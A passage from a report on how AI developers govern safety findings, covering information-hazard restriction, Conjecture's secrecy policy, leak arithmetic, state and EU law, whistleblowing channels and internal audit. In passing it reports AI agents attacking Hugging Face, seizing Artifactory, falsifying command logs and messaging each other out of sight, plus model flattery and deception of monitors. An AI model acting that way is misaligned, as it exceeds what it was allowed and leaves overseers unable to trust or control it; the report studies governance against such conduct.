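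The same formula partly explains why groups talk about what everyone knows. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five members comes up 83 per cent of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30 per cent of the time. With ten members, the shared fact comes up 97 per cent of the time, but the chance of hearing the unshared one is still 30 per cent. A company that enlarges its group to gain more specialists therefore has to make more effort to hear from each of them. Having reviewers write their verdicts before the meeting would help here too. If a flaw later caused harm, the company could also check those verdicts to see whether every reviewer had missed it or one had noticed it and failed to convince the others.

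## Restricting dangerous and confidential findings

Some findings are too dangerous or too private to share with everyone who could help review them. Before a company restricts a finding, it should work out why the finding is sensitive, because the reason affects who needs to read it and how long the restriction should last.

### Four reasons to restrict a finding

A finding may contain details that would help someone cause harm, such as the model's correction to the laboratory procedure in the invented case. Only a few specialists need these details. The danger doesn't fade much with time, since a procedure that works today will probably still work in ten years.

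An unpatched security flaw is usually dangerous for a shorter time. If a model discovers a flaw in a web browser during a test, attackers can use it until the browser's maker has written a fix and people have installed it. The developer can't simply keep the details secret, because the person who most needs them works for another company.

Personal data about users needs protection even if it couldn't help anyone build a weapon or attack a computer system. A chat log may reveal a user's illness or affair. Reviewers rarely need to know who the user is, unless they may have to warn the police, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. Staff can usually remove the identifying details and share the rest.

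Trade secrets and classified material are sensitive because a company or a government wants to control them. A developer keeps a training method secret mainly to protect its income. The government decides who may read classified material, however dangerous or harmless the developer thinks it is.

| Kind of finding | Who needs the full details | What other staff can usually see | When the restriction can end |
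|---|---|---|---|
| Details that help someone cause harm | A few specialists in the subject | The conclusion, and how sure the specialists are | Perhaps never |
| Unpatched security flaw | The people who can fix it, including those at other companies | The kind of software affected and how to reduce the risk | Once most users have installed the fix |
| Personal data about users | Whoever has to contact the user or warn someone else | The chat without identifying details | When the company deletes the data |
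| Trade secrets | Staff whose work depends on them | The effect on safety | When the secret loses its commercial value |
| Classified material | People with the right security clearance | Only what the government allows | When the government declassifies it |

One document can be sensitive in several ways. A chat log might contain a customer's name, a working attack on a bank's software and a trick for getting past the developer's filters. If staff restrict access to the whole log because of the attack, the engineers who maintain the filters may never hear about the trick.

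Companies also have an incentive to misstate why they restrict a finding, because danger is a more respectable reason than commercial value or embarrassment. An explanation can combine danger and commercial value, as Anthropic's defence of its redactions did. It would help to make staff choose a reason for every restriction from a fixed list that excludes embarrassment.

### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for dangerous information comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from true information that spreads or might spread, so even an unleaked file can pose one.

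Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the model's correction to the laboratory procedure doesn't qualify if it is wrong. But the review group doesn't know whether the correction is right when the report arrives. It has to restrict the report first and then give enough specialists access to find out whether the restriction was necessary.

Bostrom also divides these hazards into types, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Types of information hazards* describes. A data hazard is a specific piece of data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already known, because a person looking for a way to cause harm may not have realised which ones mattered.

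The distinction helps reviewers decide what to cut from a document. Deleting the laboratory procedure from the virologist's report removes the data hazard. But a sentence explaining which obstacle the model overcame might still be an idea hazard, and an email to all staff about the report might be an attention hazard.

Withholding a finding because it would draw attention to a danger needs some care, since any mention of a danger does that and a company could use this reason to hide almost anything. If an AI developer has already published its capability thresholds for biological weapons, admitting that a model is close to one of those thresholds adds very little risk, but naming the particular step that the model helped with could add a lot more.

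### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, an AI safety research company founded in 2022, tried to turn these ideas into rules. It expected that its staff, while studying how to keep AI systems under control, would also discover ways to make those systems more capable. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (July 2022) reproduces the rules it gave to employees, interns and collaborators. The company wanted outsiders to hold it to these rules, and hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely.

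The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Its examples include code that trains neural networks faster, which is roughly a data hazard, and a theory that could lead to such code, which is closer to an idea hazard. It also covers Conjecture's interest in a technique that others have already published. The company hid this interest because disclosing it would draw more attention to the technique, which makes it an attention hazard.

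Every project has one of three disclosure levels:

- Secret information can go only to named individuals, who may include people outside the company.
- Private information can go to members of stated groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another organisation. The boundaries can be fuzzy, so Conjecture advised staff to use this level sparingly.
- Public information can go to anyone.

The restriction level normally applies to a whole project or code repository, because people find it easier to keep track of one large secret than a hundred small ones. Conjecture accepted that this would also restrict some harmless information.

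The project's leader and an "appointed infohazard coordinator" were to choose the level together when a project started. They were to discuss what the project covered, where information about it already existed, who knew about it and who should. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a separate copy of the rules, lists the chief scientific officer, the chief technology officer and the research leads as his successors, in that order. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Projects that could conceivably make AI more capable were supposed to start as secret by default.

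Each secret or private project has an access document. For a secret project, it names everyone who knows the secret, always including the coordinator, and lists any facts the members have agreed to share more widely. The members keep it in a folder or repository that only they can open. Conjecture did not make one person responsible for updating it, but project leaders could check it at a quarterly review.

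A member who wants to share a secret with someone else first asks the project leader, then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objections and can veto a newcomer even if everyone else has accepted them. The rules for changing a project's secrecy level are stricter.

| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
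| Private to public | Every member, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | No procedure, because Conjecture advised against it |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator, and in most cases the project leader |

Conjecture had not yet chosen the outsiders when it published the policy, though it named four researchers as examples of people it was considering. When a private project becomes secret, members are supposed to tell everyone who already knows about it, where feasible, and add them to the list. This is sensible, because a list that left out people who learned the secret earlier would understate how many people know it.

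Staff could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally, people who did not need to know would not learn how many secret projects there were. If someone asked directly, staff were supposed to be open that a policy required them to hide things. Intentional leaks led to dismissal, including for senior managers, while honest mistakes were treated leniently so that people would report them quickly.

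The coordinator also decided whether a leak was intentional, and had to let everyone who knew the secret see how he had reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, the next person in line would decide. This is better than letting him decide his own case, but that person would normally have reported to him.

The policy is probably no longer in use. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down, and moved to the campaign group ControlAI. It is unclear how closely the company had followed the rules until then. Former staff may still be bound by the nondisclosure agreements Conjecture asked them to sign. Organisations have good reason to decide in advance who will look after the access list if they close, because the information can still be secret after that.

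### The costs of secrecy

*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, a 2023 essay on the blog beren.io, describes problems its writer had observed in AI safety research. The writer initially favoured secrecy but came to think it was justified only in exceptional cases. The essay doesn't name the organisations involved, so it is not direct evidence about Conjecture, but it covers several risks that Conjecture's rules would create.

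The most basic problem is that people who can't discuss an idea get no criticism of it. The writer had often heard colleagues describe an idea as extremely dangerous, and later found that other researchers had published it years earlier, with very mixed results. The colleagues had seldom checked, partly because they saw little point in searching the literature for an idea they did not intend to pursue.

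Having a dangerous secret also makes someone seem important, and nobody can show that the secret is worthless without seeing it. Staff who cannot explain their work to colleagues become isolated. Leaders can answer any awkward question by claiming to have reasons too dangerous to share. In the worst case, a dishonest manager can use secrecy to keep employees from comparing notes and noticing a pattern of bad behaviour.

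Conjecture acknowledged in advance that secret work could take an emotional toll, especially on young employees whose friends were mostly colleagues, and that lonely or stressed people were more likely to leak. It considered giving everyone some work they could talk about, or adding a trusted friend to a project who would know about it only in outline, but it guaranteed none of these measures. It also tried to stop secrets from becoming a mark of status, pointing out that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not, but declaring that secrets confer no status is unlikely to change how people feel about them.

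The policy's best protection against abuse was that it explicitly excluded information that would merely damage the company's reputation. A manager could still have pretended that an embarrassing result was dangerous, but an employee who saw the result could have cited the exclusion. OpenAI's limit on what staff may read in summaries covers "highly sensitive information" without defining the term, so employees have less basis for challenging a restriction.

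Forum commenters on a copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* were worried about delay. One said that outside advisers often take months over what should take days, and suggested that the coordinator answer requests to add a colleague to a secret project within two days. The same commenter thought at least two people should know all the company's secrets, because a chief executive who alone knows them all has nobody to discuss them with. Another noted that restrictions became harder to relax as more people learned a secret, because all of them had to agree.

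These objections are even more serious for a safety review group. The invented developer has four weeks until release, so it can't wait months for outside advice. Repeated work is also a risk. OpenAI employees separately noticed the agents' message board, and secrecy rules would have made it even harder for them to connect what they knew.

Conjecture prefers to keep secrets out of writing, which would be a particularly bad rule for safety findings. Written material leaks more easily, and Conjecture warned staff that deleted text can survive in a shared document's editing history. But without a written record, directors can't check what the group knew, and a chief executive who ignored a warning can claim to have misunderstood it. One complete copy in a restricted system that logs who opens it would be safer than a dozen copies in people's inboxes and much more useful than no copy.

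The rule that nobody should know how many secrets exist is also unsuitable, because reviewers can't ask about a finding they don't know exists. A register could list each restricted finding by number, with its general subject, the reason for the restriction and someone to contact, but without the dangerous details.

The *Strong Infohazard Norms* essay, by contrast, would restrict too little for this purpose. It would allow people to call an idea an information hazard only with strong evidence that it substantially advances AI, works at scale, is not already well known and has no bearing on safety. The essay proposes these conditions for research ideas, where they make some sense, but almost every safety finding would fail the last one. The virologist's report clearly bears on safety, but the company still shouldn't send the laboratory procedure to all its staff.

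### How fast the risk of a leak grows

Conjecture justified its restrictions with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them will do so is 74 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all of them will do so falls to 21 per cent.

The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each person's chance of leaking and *n* is the number of people. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent for five people, 39 per cent for fifty, and 87 per cent for the 200 employees who are supposed to receive Anthropic's full Risk Reports. To keep the chance at 5 per cent for 200 people, each person's chance of leaking could be no more than about 1 in 3,900.

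These figures hold only if people leak independently, which is doubtful. One stolen password to a shared folder could expose everyone's copy, however careful the readers were. People may also take less care when they know that hundreds of others have the same file, in which case *p* would rise with *n*. The risk also grows over time. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, five people have about a 14 per cent chance of a leak over three years.

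A company can compare this risk with the benefit of extra reviewers. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of catching a flaw, the invented rate used earlier, going from five independent reviewers to ten adds 14 percentage points to the chance that at least one catches it. If each also has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak rises by about 5 points. Adding the reviewers may be worthwhile if a missed flaw would be as harmful as a leak.

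If the reviewers share the blind spot described in the previous section, the same five extra people raise the chance of catching the flaw by only 2 percentage points, but still raise the risk of a leak by 5. One outsider with different training would raise the chance of catching the flaw by 13 points and the risk of a leak by only 1. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company worried about leaks should start by removing readers who know the same things as the others, rather than by excluding outsiders.

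### When one person can release a finding, or bury it

Leaks can also come from people who honestly believe the public should know. Suppose five employees know about a finding that would do more harm than good if published. Each has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If any of them can publish it alone, the chance that someone will is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the person most in favour of acting decides the outcome, and that person may be the one who has misjudged the consequences most.

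If the five decide by majority vote, at least three must make the same mistake for the decision to be wrong, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. Conjecture's rule that every member must agree would reduce it to roughly one in three million.

However, requiring unanimity can also block findings that should be published. If publishing would do more good than harm, and each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly opposing it, at least one will block it 23 per cent of the time. A majority vote would wrongly block it only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Unanimity is therefore reasonable for a procedure that could help someone make a weapon, because publishing it cannot be undone, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether other teams can read about a fault in a filter.

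The unilateralist's curse applies to restricting information too. If any of five people can mark a finding as secret without anyone else's agreement, and each independently does so for 5 per cent of the findings that should be shared, the company will hide 23 per cent of those findings. Conjecture came close to this by making it easy to start a project as secret. A better rule would let anyone restrict a finding immediately but require a second person to confirm the restriction within a few days.

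These figures hold only if people make mistakes independently. If all five read the same misleading summary, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance of error would be close to 5 per cent under any of these rules. They may also share an interest in the company's success. A majority of employees who own shares might vote to keep a damaging report private even though publishing it would protect the public. The curse is a good argument against one person publishing dangerous details, but a weak one against taking a suppressed warning to the board or a regulator, who can check it without making it public.

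### Full details for a few people and a conclusion for everyone

A company can reduce the conflict between secrecy and review by giving different versions of a finding to different people. In the invented case, the full report might go only to the tester, the second virologist and one member of the review group who knows enough biology to follow their argument. If each of the three has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the overall chance of a leak is about 3 per cent.

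The rest of the review group, the engineers who maintain the filter and the incident response team would get a summary. It should describe the kind of request that got past the filter, how often this happened, the model version and how much the answer would help a novice, but it doesn't need to include the answer itself. The engineers may also need some of the tester's questions, which are less dangerous than the model's replies but could still reveal which step is difficult.

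The company could then tell all staff that the model had given dangerous help in a biology test, what the review group recommended and what the chief executive decided. If 1,000 people receive this message and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing it on, it will almost certainly get out, so the company should write it as if for the public.

The summary is the hardest version to write, because most people who discuss the finding will see nothing else. As far as possible, it needs to record any disagreement between the specialists and the reasons for it. The tester should not write it alone, since she may leave out doubts about her own work, and neither should a manager who wants to release the model. Readers should also be able to ask the specialists questions. An engineer could ask whether the dangerous answer depended on information that the filter already blocks, and a virologist could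 answer without revealing the procedure.

Some findings should be shared more widely as they become less dangerous. If each restriction had a review date, someone would have to justify keeping it. This matters because nobody gets into trouble for leaving an old file locked. For an unpatched flaw, the date could depend on when the flaw is fixed. For a pathogen procedure, reviewers might renew the restriction at every review but could still release more of the reasoning around the procedure.

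### Telling other companies and governments

Developers need separate arrangements for sharing findings with outsiders, who can fix some problems that the developers can't. After its agents took control of Artifactory in July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker about seven weeks before publishing its technical report. This is the usual approach to a security flaw, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before making the flaw public.

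The developer's own managers need a report as well as the maker of the affected product. The maker needed technical details of the flaw, whereas OpenAI's leaders needed to know why the agents had been looking for flaws.

The company that needs the details may also be a competitor. For example, the two previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Astra used in testing were in Google's Chrome browser. A developer should report a flaw to a competitor as quickly as it would to anyone else, since the product's users are at risk. If it considers how its model found the flaw a trade secret, it can leave that out of the report.

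A style of question that gets past one company's biology filter may well get past another's. The first company can warn other developers by sharing the style of question and how it improved its filter, while leaving out the dangerous answers. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biological test results offer a starting point. Each company receiving these warnings also needs a named person to read them.

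Governments may be able to do things that other developers can't, such as warn hospitals, compare reports from several companies or check a finding against intelligence. But many officials may see a report, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Some agencies might also want to use an unpatched flaw rather than help fix it. The developer can therefore leave the dangerous details out of a short first notice and give them to a named official through a secure system.

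### Why nuclear findings may need cleared staff

Nuclear weapons are a special case because the law may restrict a finding before the company has decided how to handle it. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is generally treated as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government secrets. How far the government could enforce this against a private company is disputed, but a developer that ignores the rule takes a legal risk.

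Classification makes ordinary testing of nuclear answers difficult. A virologist can check a model's answer against published research and her own experience, but a physicist without a security clearance can check a nuclear answer only against public sources. The most worrying answers would be correct ones that are not in those sources. The physicist might not recognise such an answer, and if she did, she might have created a classified document on an ordinary office computer.

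A developer can hire people with security clearances, ask government specialists to run the tests, or do both. Government specialists know which answers are dangerous, but they may be allowed to tell the company only that a model passed or failed. Cleared employees can hear more of the reasoning and help engineers improve the safeguards, but they can't explain that reasoning to colleagues who lack clearances. They also need approved rooms and computers for the work.

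When only specialists can see the evidence for a finding, most of the review group has to accept their conclusion without seeing it. The group can still ask the specialists which version of the model they tested, whether the safeguards were on, how long they spent and whether any of them disagreed. If those answers are classified too, the group should tell the decision-maker that it has not been able to review the finding, rather than record its approval.

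## Who checks the review group: legal duties, internal audit and outside evaluators

A review group can misjudge a finding, restrict it without good reason or give in to an executive. Its members are unlikely to report themselves, so someone else has to check their work. Governments now require some checks by law, and developers can add others, such as an internal audit team or an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

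### The European code's four responsibilities

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice describes one way to meet them. Signing it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance by other means. The European Commission was due to start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026.

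Companies that sign the code have to divide four responsibilities among their directors, executives and staff. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* also suggests who should hold each one.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
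| Ownership | Managing the risks from models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether these arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

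A company that follows these suggestions normally counts as meeting the requirement. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to a single director.

A head of product usually wants to release the model, but making that person responsible for risk has two advantages. The people who control the work are best placed to change it, and they might take less care if safety were entirely someone else's job. A review group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) mostly provides support and monitoring.

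The rule that the monitoring executive must not also run research could be awkward for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, was its chief science officer when he took the post. Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to a different executive, or it could argue that its division of work is suitable.

Directors also have to check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook. OpenAI's monitors were off during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Running them would have taken a little more computing power, and a director who asked about resources might have discovered that they were off.

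The code requires less when it comes to staff attitudes. It gives examples of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, but companies don't have to run them. Such a survey would be an easy way to check on a review group, and could have shown whether the worried employees in Axios's November article were a majority or a small minority.

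A company has to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, and sometimes to national authorities, by a deadline that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report doesn't need to explain the root cause and can state what the company does not yet know. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is a sensible way to get early notice without forcing staff to guess. But the reports go to authorities, so such a deadline would not by itself have ended the 30-day wait before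 OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach.

### California's rules for staff reports and incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been binding law since the beginning of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties relevant here apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

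These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance practices and how they review risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

This gives some legal force to rules that a company wrote for itself. Executives can still change the rules if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, but they can no longer simply ignore a veto that the framework gives to a review group.

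The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Skipping a review could be a violation if OpenAI's framework makes SAG responsible for reviewing every covered release, but not if it only says that SAG "may" review a release. It would also be hard to show that Google DeepMind had ignored an "appropriate governance function", because the company has never named it.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to give certain employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response.

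It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. This gives the directors a source of information that the review group and the chief executive do not control. OpenAI's framework does not clearly provide one. But a report made just after one briefing could take three months to reach the board, and the developer in the invented case plans to release its model in four weeks. A company that wants its directors to hear about such a report before release would have to brief them sooner than the law requires.

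The process covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The virologist in the invented case would probably qualify. An engineer who maintained OpenAI's package store and noticed agents leaving messages there might not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

The subject matter is narrow too. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Staff worried about GPT-4o's flattery or the Tumbler Ridge account would have needed another way to raise their concerns.

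Covered employees can also take such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause for their belief, and the company cannot use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The provision does not list journalists, so it would not cover an employee who took the same concern to Axios.

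Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
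- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

As far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could probably count only as deception. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records of their commands, but the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied. A company that waits for a clear legal duty before telling anyone may therefore stay silent about some alarming behaviour.

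California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. Only officials who need to know can read the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests.

When a developer publishes documents under the law, it may redact them only to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the full text for five years. Much of what an outsider would need to check a company's argument may qualify as a trade secret.

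### Earlier reports in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026.

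Both states copied much of California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will not want to avoid all three states. The article also gives the start dates for the Illinois law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Beginning of 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
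| Internal governance | Must be in the published framework | Must be in the published framework, in detail | Must be in the published framework |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Employee reports | Anonymous internal process with monthly updates | No equivalent process | Confidential reporting channels |
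| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

The 72-hour period in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts when the developer decides that a critical incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. It also means that a review group can't treat its own verdict as the start of the 72 hours, because staff may know enough days before the group meets.

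New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles internal governance, whereas California requires only a description of the company's approach. Google DeepMind describes its governance structure in a single paragraph that names no body, which looks hard to defend under New York's wording. Large developers must also give New York three named contacts who will answer the state's questions. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

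Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other states requires one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also has rules on what auditors can access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that developers must also submit regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

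The California and New York laws are much better at revealing poor governance than at preventing it, because neither requires a developer to have a review group or sets a minimum size or voting rule for one. A company could comply by describing a process in which the chief executive reads the test results and decides alone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble the assurance and oversight measures in the European code.

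A signatory that never appointed an auditor would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. A company could make the promise stronger fairly simply by writing the auditor into the framework it publishes under SB 53, since it would then have to comply or change the framework publicly. Whether the signatories do this would be a good test of how seriously they take the accord.

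### How the companies' reporting channels compare

Staff often try to solve a problem internally before going to the authorities. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report financial misconduct. Three-quarters of those who received awards had first raised the matter inside their organisations. All of them eventually reported to the Commission, so the figure doesn't show how often internal reports succeed, but it suggests that companies usually get a chance to act.

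AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares the whistleblowing and ethics channels at seven leading developers. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed what the companies had disclosed publicly. It found that the channels differed widely in which concerns they covered, how well they protected people from retaliation and how independent the reviews were. As with SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, this method may underrate a company that has good rules but keeps them private.

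The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives an idea of how much developers' whistleblowing policies differ. It scored eight developers in November 2025, with a highest mark of 10.

| Company | Overall | Clear and broad range of concerns | Protection from retaliation | Impartial person to receive reports | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
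| Google | 4.9 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three best companies are fairly good at telling staff what they can report and promising not to punish them, but poor at explaining what happens after a report. None of the eight companies gave staff a right to appeal the result of an investigation, or checked for retaliation for at least a year afterwards. An employee who reported that a review group had ignored a danger might never learn whether anyone had looked into it.

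Some of these scores are probably out of date. Anthropic got 0 for making its policy accessible, but it published revised rules in March 2026. Google got 2 for giving feedback to the employee within three months, and every other company got 0. The monthly updates that California law requires should have improved this for the employees it covers.

In its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, so staff have to rely on Google's code of conduct. The code covers the extended workforce as well as employees and includes a promise not to retaliate. Google gave the institute further details in a survey, so its scores are based partly on information that isn't public.

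In the same survey, the answers to which are printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some companies listed the board or its audit committee, alongside their legal and human resources departments, as responsible for the reporting channels. At least one named only its compliance or legal department. Lawyers may investigate competently, but they also have to protect the company from lawsuits, so an employee who wants to accuse an executive may doubt whether they are impartial.

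Staff may also judge a company by how it treats outsiders who ask about internal reporting. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign on internal reporting channels. The letter is evidence about only one company, but it would probably not encourage that company's employees to use an anonymous hotline.

Even a good reporting channel works only if somebody notices a problem and is willing to report it. Some of Anthropic's contractor chats lacked biological weapons filters for eleven months, and nobody reported it, presumably because nobody knew. Finding such faults requires someone whose job is to look for them.

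### The three lines model

Many companies divide this work according to the three lines model, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends for AI. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives them expert advice and also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent than internal audit.

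In the invented case, the engineers who maintain the filter are in the first line and the review group is in the second. An internal auditor would check whether the group had obtained a second virologist's opinion, whether someone had repeated the test with safeguards, and whether the directors had heard about the chief executive's decision to keep the release date. The auditor would not try to determine whether the model's laboratory advice would work.

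A second-line team has to help the people it criticises, which can limit how critical it is. OpenAI, for example, wants SAG's recommendations to be as non-disruptive as possible. An audit team has less reason to worry about this because it does not need the product team's goodwill to give advice.

Most listed companies use the model, and it is especially popular in finance, though Schuett acknowledges that it has critics. A developer that has internal auditors may be using them to check its accounts rather than its safety tests. SaferAI gave the companies low scores for internal audit, which suggests that their safety frameworks contained little about it.

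### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett expects an audit team to help in three ways. It could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. The second benefit would address the main weakness in OpenAI's structure, which is that the directors get their information from the company's leadership. An auditor who reports to the board could read SAG's records and tell the directors if the chair had settled a dispute they never heard about.

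Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These findings are encouraging, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. A method that catches false invoices may also be worse at catching a badly designed biology test.

The first limit Schuett acknowledges is that auditors create friction by requesting interviews and documents from people who are already busy, often just before a release. Some of this disruption is unavoidable, but auditors could do much of their work between releases rather than, for example, interrupt a virologist's urgent test to ask how she records her tests.

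Senior managers can also capture an audit team, so that it stops challenging them. They might control its budget, or its members might hope for a better job elsewhere in the company. The board could reduce this risk by choosing the head of audit and setting that person's pay, though this would help less if the directors were too close to the chief executive.

The third limit is that the quality of an audit depends on the people who conduct it. Redwood Research criticised a fault that exposed models' reasoning to the system that rewarded them and affected 8 per cent of Anthropic's training environments. If an auditor picks *n* environments at random and recognises the fault whenever it appears, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.92ⁿ. A sample of 36 would give a 95 per cent chance, and with a sample of 100 the auditor would miss the fault only about once in 4,000 attempts.

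If the auditor recognises the fault only half the time, the chance of finding it in a sample of 36 environments falls to 77 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know that exposing the reasoning is a problem won't find it in a sample of any size. Random checks are also poor at finding rare faults. If the fault affected one environment in a thousand, even a perfect auditor would have less than a 4 per cent chance of finding it in a sample of 36.

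### A design for an audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which Francesca Gomez and colleagues published in December 2025, turns Schuett's general case into practical choices. The first is what to audit, where they distinguish three levels and compare how quickly the results go out of date, how much the work costs and how much it delays releases.

| Level | What auditors check | Results go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
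|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities and safeguards such as filters are reliable | Quickly | High | High |
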